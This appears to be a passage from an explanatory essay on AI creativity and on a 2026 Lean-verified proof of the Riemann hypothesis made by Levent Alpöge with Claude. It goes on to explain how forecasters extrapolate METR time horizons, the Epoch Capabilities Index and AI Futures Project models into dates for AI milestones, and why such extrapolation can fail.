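Machines can produce poems, stories and songs. Their short works can be good, because trained writers who didn't know the source preferred the fine-tuned model's prose to that of their peers. It remains open whether machines can write good novels. It also remains open whether AI can equal the best artists, since none of these experiments had expert judges compare AI's work with those artists' own full-length work.

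None of the tests is evidence for or against Geoffrey Jefferson's claim that a machine could not feel. They are evidence against Douglas Hofstadter's view that a program would need human-like emotions to make beautiful music, if today's systems lack such emotions and listeners find their music beautiful as well as realistic.

The tests also do not settle whether a machine can originate a work. In most of them, people supplied the theme, the outline or the author to imitate. This leaves a model room to combine ideas in new ways and to do what Margaret Boden called exploring a style, but little chance to transform a style. To test whether it can, researchers would have to let an AI choose its own subject and form, and then ask experts whether anyone had written that way before.

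## Original work in mathematics and science

Mathematics is a better place to look for original work by AI than fiction in the style of Han Kang, because a model that proves a theorem for the first time has no earlier proof to copy. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is almost certainly correct, but no one yet understands it fully, and it is hard to say how much of the work was Claude's.

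### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are divisible only by themselves and 1. They become rarer as numbers get larger, and no simple pattern shows where the next one will fall. A formula called the logarithmic integral predicts quite accurately how many there are below a given number. It predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true count is 78,498, an error of 130. Below a trillion there are 37.6 billion primes, and the error is 38,263.

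In 1859, Bernhard Riemann linked these errors to the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, where s is a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. The sum is finite only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every other value of s except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis states that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

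The larger the real part of a zero, the larger the errors it causes. If the hypothesis is true, the error in counting primes below x never grows much faster than √x, which is a million when x is a trillion. A zero with a real part of 3/4 would keep producing errors of roughly x^(3/4), which is a billion for the same x. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". A proof of the hypothesis confirms all of them at once.

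Alpöge also claims a broader result, the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions multiply the terms of the zeta series by a repeating pattern of numbers and describe how many primes fall into each of several sequences, such as the numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9. He expects the method to prove the extended Riemann hypothesis, which covers still more functions, but he has not yet done this.

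### Who did what

Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note on his website. According to Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann*, the note lists twenty steps dated between 6 October and 16 November, and Alpöge says he chose the direction and the analogies to explore.

The work builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler version of the hypothesis, which limits how many solutions an equation can have. The method uses a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a tenfold zero, there can be at most 100 solutions. The method uses derivatives to check for repeats, because a repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative. For example, (x − 2)² and its derivative are both zero at x = 2, whereas x − 2 has a derivative of 1 there. Whole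 numbers have no derivatives, so mathematicians had no obvious way to apply the method to Riemann's original problem.

The blogger Zvi quotes long passages from the note in his post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In them, Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simplified "toy" problem, one of which was already new. This led him and Claude to try chains of theta lifts, transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in the chain does the job of one repeat of a zero. Claude then suggested using a chain of √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that there were tens of such moments.

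The mathematician said Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He based his description of them on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

This division of labour is Alpöge's own account, and he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. The note appeared the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, a coincidence Alpöge called "horrible". Anthropic gains if people think Claude did most of the work. But Alpöge gives up personal credit for one of the most prestigious results in mathematics by attributing most of the work to Claude, which makes his account more believable. Outsiders would need the full record of his exchanges with Claude to divide the credit precisely.

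An earlier attempt suggests that Alpöge's direction mattered. In August, Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved a new result about the zeta function and volunteered to write it up as a paper. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Three months later, Claude helped to solve it using Alpöge's analogies, though Anthropic may have used a stronger model the second time, which could also explain the success. In October, OpenAI had also announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that only rules out zeros whose real part is very close to 1.

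### What the computers checked

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean rather than a conventional paper. Lean is a language for formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof step by step. One part of Lean, the elaborator, expands the author's code into elementary logical steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the ones before. The elaborator is large and may contain mistakes, but the kernel will reject a faulty step whoever or whatever produced it.

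Human referees struggle with proofs of this size. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson claimed to have proved that there is no tighter way to stack spheres than the one greengrocers use for oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was "99 percent sure" that the proof was right, so Hales set out to have a computer check it, which took until 2014. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* tells this story and gives four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed for any proof in Lean, eight days before Alpöge's announcement. The answers for the Riemann proof are as follows:

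1. *Does the file state the right theorem?* Lean can't tell whether a statement is the famous problem or an easier one that resembles it. However, Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and Alpöge used the library's version.
2. *Does the code compile?* All 175,187 files do.
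3. *Does it prove exactly that theorem?* Comparison tools found that it does, and the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
4. *Does it exploit a bug in Lean?* Several kernels written by different people accepted the proof, and they are unlikely to share a bug.

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities jointly certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the kernels, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran his own checks, put the chance of something being wrong at "approximately zero".

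The joint statement certified the classical hypothesis. The best evidence for the generalised result comes from individual mathematicians. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes checks of all five main theorems in the code, including the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, that found no errors. It also explains why each theorem's formal statement means what it should. The evidence for the generalised result is therefore nearly as strong as for the classical one, but the result doesn't automatically extend to wider classes of functions, according to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

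### What mathematicians still lack

Nobody has read the whole proof. Alpöge later said he was joking when he wrote that a version in ordinary language would run to more than 250,000 pages, a figure newspapers repeated. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge also admitted the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

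On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, and by the next day it had passed all of Rubinstein's checks.

Explaining the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's draft guide has 265 pages and derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen numbered assumptions, none of which it proves outright. Holtz's short derivation, posted on 2 December in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), leaves one key bound unproved. The Lean proof fills these gaps in the human explanations, but in a form that people can't easily follow. An earlier result gives some reason for optimism. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis took 49 pages, and Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*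 reports that within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page.

Mathematicians disagree about how much the missing explanation matters. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal thought Alpöge should have explained the proof better before releasing it, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*.

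Yates, by contrast, thinks people will remember this as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the most difficult of all mental endeavours, which goes further than the evidence. Claude did what no mathematician had managed in 167 years, but a mathematician chose the direction. The result shows that a person with Claude can outdo people without it, but not what Claude could have done alone.

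The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 2000. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement one "of historic significance", but the institute has not decided whether Alpöge can receive the prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Bridson as saying, "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the institute cannot award the prize before the end of 2028.

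A rival proof may also emerge. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft of more than 900 pages without AI, and its existence became public within hours of Alpöge's announcement. Masullo says the draft is far from ready and has many problems.

### Other claims from 2026

Shortly before the Riemann proof, on 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved another of the Clay Institute's problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. The problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity in the mathematical sense. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that OpenAI spent 15 million dollars and ran 10,000 AI systems in parallel.

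OpenAI's result was about fluids under a smooth outside force. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released their own results on how related equations break down under such a force. They started from the work of the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years developing the basic idea. The strategy in this case came from people, even where AI did much of the later work.

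A dispute over credit followed. Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes it as stronger than OpenAI's. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote a post that day about an "unforced" Navier–Stokes singularity, one that arises with no outside force. The joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities doesn't cover any of the Navier–Stokes work, and these claims are too recent to meet the Clay Institute's two-year rule.

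In its largest release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Superinteressante counts 377 results among them, including the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Many came with Lean proofs, and McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, checked that all the Lean files were internally consistent, though he didn't claim to understand them. This check confirms that the steps follow, but someone still has to check that each file states the theorem its manuscript describes. OpenAI said that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

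### Why proofs suit AI

Formal verification makes unreliable models useful. Suppose a model gets each step of an argument right 99 percent of the time. Its chance of getting a thousand steps right in a row is about 0.004 percent. If a computer checks every step, the model can redo the one in a hundred that fails, and the finished proof contains no errors.

Checking also takes little computing time. One of the independent kernels, nanoda, checked the whole Riemann proof in 28 minutes on a computer running 80 threads. Fast checking suits training by trial and error, and it lets a model make many attempts while searching for a proof.

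Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. If so, the proof is evidence for the self-improvement step of the singularity thesis. But AI research is only partly like mathematics, because testing a new training method may take a large training run and gives only a noisy score, whereas a kernel checks a proof quickly and conclusively. AI research is most like mathematics in narrow tasks such as making code run faster, and least like it in deciding which large experiment is worth running.

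Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that a model might prove the Riemann hypothesis but struggle to plan a wedding. This is the main problem with Alexandr Wang's inference from one proof to every other field. That proof is a single success in the field where results are easiest to check, so neither Yudkowsky's prediction nor the opposite one follows from it.

### Experimental science

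An experimental discovery takes longer to confirm, and it can be just as hard to say who made it. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

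If the Copenhagen group is right, Claude may still have contributed something useful, such as an explanation of results the group already had. To find out, someone would have to compare what the group told Claude with what Claude concluded. Confirming that the enzymes work as described is a separate task that requires laboratory experiments.

The enzyme case also shows why originality is easier to establish in mathematics. No one had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude can't have learned one from its training data. In biology, a fact may be well known inside one laboratory years before it is published, so a model that learns it from a scientist's question can seem to have discovered it.

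### New ideas and known ones

In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure" that a solution needs either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that seemed unrelated. The proof is closer to a new connection than to a new type of mathematics. It adapts Stepanov's method from 1969 and draws on a wide range of published results in modern number theory. Theta lifts were also known, but their use as a substitute for repeated zeros, in a chain whose length grows with the range of primes, seems to be new.

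In Margaret Boden's terms, the proof looks like a combination of familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, and perhaps an exploration of an existing theory much further than people had taken it. It may also have transformed part of number theory, but no one can judge that from millions of lines of code. If the proof reduces to a short argument built around one surprising idea, that idea may deserve to be called new mathematics. The achievement may be more one of calculation if the proof can't be shortened much, since no person would have had the patience to finish it. Sernau's version suggests that a shorter argument is possible, although much of the original length may just have been careless code.

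Riemann posed the problem, generations of mathematicians decided that it mattered, and Alpöge decided to work on it. Claude therefore hasn't met Charles Sanders Peirce's standard that a machine should find its own problems. The August result comes closer, because Claude found a theorem that Anthropic hadn't asked for and considered it worth writing up, but it did so while working on a problem that people had assigned.

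The approach came partly from Alpöge and partly from Claude, and both contributions were probably necessary. Alpöge supplied the toy problem and the analogy, without which Claude might never have looked in the right place. But Claude decided that a chain should have √X links, which is also a choice of approach, and a mathematician who suggested that to a colleague would expect to be a co-author.

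Tao thinks mathematicians should put less emphasis on being the first to prove a result and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining a proof, refereeing it and finding its best form. AI systems have helped with this part of mathematics too. Claude helped Sernau shorten the Riemann proof, and Rubinstein wrote his guide to it with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini.

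## How a trend is turned into a date

The Riemann proof is evidence of what a mathematician and Claude could do in November 2026. Forecasters who want to know what AI will do by 2028 usually extend a trend, in five steps:

1. Choose a measure of capability that has risen fairly steadily.
2. Fit a growth rate to its past values.
3. Choose the value that counts as the milestone.
4. Adjust the growth rate for anything that could change it, especially AI's help with AI research.
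5. Calculate when the measure will reach the milestone.

Forecasters take the growth rate mostly from data but rely much more on judgment to choose the milestone and the adjustment, and changing either can move the date by years.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50 percent time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that an AI completes half the time. METR finds it as follows:

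1. People with relevant expertise attempt a large set of tasks, mainly in software, while METR times them. The length of a task is the average time of the successful attempts, or an estimate if nobody succeeded.
2. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR records how often they succeed.
3. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's horizon.

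The curve has the form

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and k is how steeply success falls. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, h was at least 16 hours, and the 80 percent horizon was about 3.1 hours. If h was exactly 16 hours, k is about 0.84. The model would then succeed at 91 percent of one-hour tasks and 32 percent of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week.

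A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks that take a person 16 hours, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace a person for two working days. The 16 hours are human time, and an agent may finish much sooner.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
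| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR plots these horizons against the models' release dates and fits a trend. It first estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 it released a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis of the revision, horizons that double every three and a half months grow about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the original estimate.

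The figure for Mythos is a lower bound because METR had too few tasks long enough to test it. METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and the longest task in the set took about 30 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) is METR's update, published on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, on which models did worse. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, but the doubling time is close to the four months in other recent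 estimates.

The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may come from only a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

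If the horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the forecast date moves by only about five months, because 2.3 is 1.2 doublings and each doubling takes four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which might affect the doubling time itself. Stronger people would finish the hard tasks sooner than the people who timed the easy ones would have, so long tasks would look shorter than they are and METR would underestimate the growth.

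### Epoch's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of tasks. It combines 37 benchmarks into one score, as Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a review of the evidence from shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos. A simple average of the benchmark results wouldn't work, because developers test different models on different benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. Epoch instead estimates a capability C for every model, along with a difficulty D and a slope a for every benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the results through the formula

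benchmark score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50 percent, one at 160 should score 73 percent, and one at 180 should score 95 percent. As models approach a perfect score, each additional ten points of capability raises the score by less, so harder benchmarks are needed to distinguish the best models. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

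The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the fit determines every other score. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places by the time Hong tested them on Epoch's own work.

Epoch estimates that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI tracks its own version, which has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. At these rates, the top score would rise from 167 to between about 200 and 205 by the end of 2028. But nobody knows whether an AI that scored 200 would surpass people in every field, so a forecaster has to link the index to something else to get a date.

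The choice of benchmarks also affects the trend. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months, while outside estimates placed it on the existing trend in Epoch's version. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics counts for more in Epoch's. A reader replied that the outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's scores, so the two results didn't come from separate tests of Mythos.

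Todd also used Anthropic's index to guess Mythos's time horizons before METR published any. He got about 40 hours for 50 percent success and 6 hours for 80 percent. METR's figure for 80 percent was about half his estimate. The index and the time horizons rise together, but one can be estimated only roughly from the other.

### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose the milestone is a 50 percent horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year of 50 40-hour weeks. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon has to grow 125-fold, which is about seven doublings (2^7 = 128). At four months per doubling, that takes 28 months, so a trend that starts in March 2026 reaches the milestone in July 2028.

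The table repeats the calculation with other inputs. The dates are arithmetic and nobody's forecast.

| Starting horizon | Time per doubling | Doublings needed | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 89 days | 7.0 | late 2027 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 4 months | 7.0 | mid-2028 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 4 months until the end of 2026, then 207 days | 7.0 | summer 2029 |
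| 16 hours, March 2026 | 207 days | 7.0 | early 2030 |
| 3.1 hours (80% success), March 2026 | 4 months | 9.3 | spring 2029 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months | 5.6 | spring 2028 |

The doubling time affects the date most. With a doubling time of 89 days, the rate METR measured for models since 2024, the milestone arrives more than two years earlier than with 207 days (just under seven months), which is close to the original trend. The third row follows a possibility raised in *METR Time Horizons*, which expected growth to slow again once training by trial and error took up a large share of companies' computing power.

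Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent delays the date by about nine months. The true starting point may also be higher than 16 hours. If Mythos had a horizon of 40 hours, as Todd guessed, and the horizon doubled every four months, the date would move from July 2028 to early 2028. The last row uses the reported figures from METR's November update and assumes that they refer to 50 percent success and apply from the month of GPT-6 Astra's release.

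The choice of milestone affects the date about as much as the doubling time does. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches a working month in spring 2027 and ten working years in summer 2029. Neither length is obviously connected to surpassing humans in every field, because the tasks are mostly software tasks and the horizon is measured against the time a competent person takes, not against the best person's work.

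### Why forecasters bend the curve

All these calculations assume that the doubling time stays constant or rises, but many forecasters expect it to fall. One reason is that longer tasks may not need many new skills. Todd reports the argument that an AI that can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for tasks lasting several weeks should also be able to handle tasks lasting several months. A commenter on his post objected that a junior developer who can deliver a large feature in a few weeks is still not ready to lead a project of a million lines of code. The objection is reasonable, since leading such a project involves decisions that shorter tasks never require, but it may only mean that growth in the horizon speeds up later.

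The other main reason is feedback from AI research, which would shorten the doubling time even if every doubling were as hard as the last.

A small change in the doubling time can move the forecast date a lot. If the first doubling from 16 hours takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28, and the trend reaches a working year in December 2027. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, which makes this hyperbolic growth. Even a mild acceleration of this kind therefore puts a singularity in the equation unless some later limit stops it.

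### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project published its first model in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains that one of the model's methods extended METR's trend until AI became a superhuman coder. Such a coder could do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

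In December 2025 the group replaced the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the date earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, changed his median, the date by which he thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

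That median was for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead no longer wanted to rely on time horizons to predict when one would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they wrote that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

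They added two other ways to set the milestone. The first uses the leading AI company's annual revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. They guessed how much such a company would earn with an Automated Coder, converted that revenue to an ECI score, and used the index's growth to estimate when AI would reach that score. The second, which they trusted most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

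An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The date depends heavily on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. If the uplift was 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, the same calculation gives September 2027. An uplift of 1.2, near the top of the range from METR's trial with developers, gives May 2029. Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, revenue and uplift gave nearly the same date, but he had supplied the estimates for all three himself.

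In the full model, computing power, human labour and AI labour drive software progress, which raises capability and so increases the amount of AI labour. The group converts capability to an ECI score by assuming that each tenfold increase in training computing power adds the same number of points. In August it started the score at 161 and had it rising by 15 points a year.

Besides the feedback through research, automation itself makes growth faster than exponential. Suppose that AI does its share of the coding instantly and people do the rest. If AI's share is 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent, programmers are 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 or 10 times as fast as they would be without AI. Speed therefore rises by a quarter when the share goes from 50 to 60 percent, but doubles when it goes from 80 to 90 percent. In the group's model, the automated share of coding follows an S-shaped curve that eventually reaches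 100 percent, because the forecasters think it unrealistic that people will always be better at some important coding tasks.

The August version also accounted for the time developers need to train a new model before they can benefit from most new methods. This made very rapid progress after the Automated Coder less likely in its forecast.

The forecasters then changed the model's results by hand. Halstead thought the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60 percent. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

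### The November 2026 update

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) released a new forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* concluded that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This is consistent with adding 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to a historical rate of 1, which gives 1.72.

The figure refers to the overall pace of progress, not to staff productivity. Todd had estimated in the spring that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at less than 4 percent.

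| | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of AI progress due to AI | Kokotajlo: under 4% chance of 1.7 times or more by November | 1.7 times, inferred from METR's report |
| Comparison with *AI 2027* | progress 70–90% as fast as in the scenario | speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the scenario |
| Kokotajlo's forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 50% chance before 2029 | likely in 2027 |
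| Lifland's median for SAR | about 2030 | 2027 |

Lifland's earlier median comes from a post of his that Zvi quotes. All the forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They define SAR as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

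They reached the date for SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software-only singularity | some time in 2027 |
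| Keep only the runs of the full model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. The first method assumes that automation brings no further acceleration and still gives 2027, because the recent pace is already faster than the historical one. The forecast therefore depends less on runaway growth than the group's earlier ones did, but it still assumes that the faster pace will last and that the group has correctly estimated the level of taste needed for SAR.

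The full model gives the earliest date because of how the group filtered its simulations. The model simulates many possible futures, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. The group discarded those that didn't match METR's estimate and looked at when SAR arrived in the rest. In the typical remaining future, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, and automation sped up progress further from there. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later.

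Filtering is a sensible way to learn from a surprise if the model is broadly right and some inputs were wrong. If the model itself is wrong, the few futures that match November's figure may match it for the wrong reasons, and what happens next in them is a poor guide to what will actually happen. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their error but reached no strong conclusion, and they called that analysis highly preliminary.

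The methods give dates that are closer together than independent estimates would probably be. The methods based on reported productivity and automation levels both use Anthropic's figures about its own work, while the filtered model and the extension of research taste both use METR's estimate for Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress came mainly from a change in training that can't be repeated, most of these dates would be too early.

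All the group's forecasts since August assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this. Some forecasters had assumed no slowdown, while the published notes implied there would be one. The November update calls for companies to pause or slow down. If they do, the absence of SAR at the end of 2027 won't show that the forecast was wrong.

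## Where extrapolation can fail

Each of these dates depends on a trend continuing past the last measurement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, calls careless extrapolation of this kind the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby that weighs 8 pounds at birth and doubles its weight in five months would pass a trillion pounds at age fifteen if it kept doubling at that pace. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus applied the phrase to a forecast that Anthropic's revenue would reach $2 trillion in 2030.

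### How an S-curve hides

A logistic curve, the simplest kind of S-curve, starts out almost exactly exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. Its equation is

L = K/(1 + e^(−rt))

where K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t is the time since the curve passed half its ceiling (negative before then). The exponential it resembles early on is E = K × e^(rt). Dividing one by the other gives

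L/E = 1 − L/K

The S-curve is therefore below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling that it has reached. It is 10 percent below at a tenth of the ceiling and 50 percent below at half. The table shows both curves starting at 1 percent of the ceiling, with an initial doubling time of four months.

| Months | S-curve (% of ceiling) | Exponential (% of ceiling) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
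| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 14 | 10 | 11 | 10% |
| 27 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 39 | 90 | 900 | 90% |

If each measurement can be wrong by 20 percent, a forecaster at month 14 has more than a year of data that fit an exponential and a logistic curve equally well. If growth is logistic, the exponential forecast is ten times too high about two years later. Time-horizon measurements have errors larger than 20 percent. Tracking the doubling time wouldn't help the forecaster notice the slowdown much earlier, because it lengthens from 4 months to only 4.4 at a tenth of the ceiling, and reaches 8 months at half.

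This argument shows only that a slowdown could be close. If the ceiling for time horizons were 160 hours, Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours would be a tenth of it, and no model would reach a working year of 2,000 hours. With a ceiling of 160,000 hours, the S-curve would still be within about 1 percent of the exponential at 2,000 hours, so the forecast date for reaching a working year would hardly change. A critic therefore needs a reason to think that the ceiling is low.

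A new method can also drive progress while an older one is levelling off. OpenAI has published log-perplexity scores, which measure how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Lower scores are better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score then hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Reasoning models made rapid progress during that plateau, which anyone tracking only pretraining would have missed. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 was far ahead of GPT-5.2.

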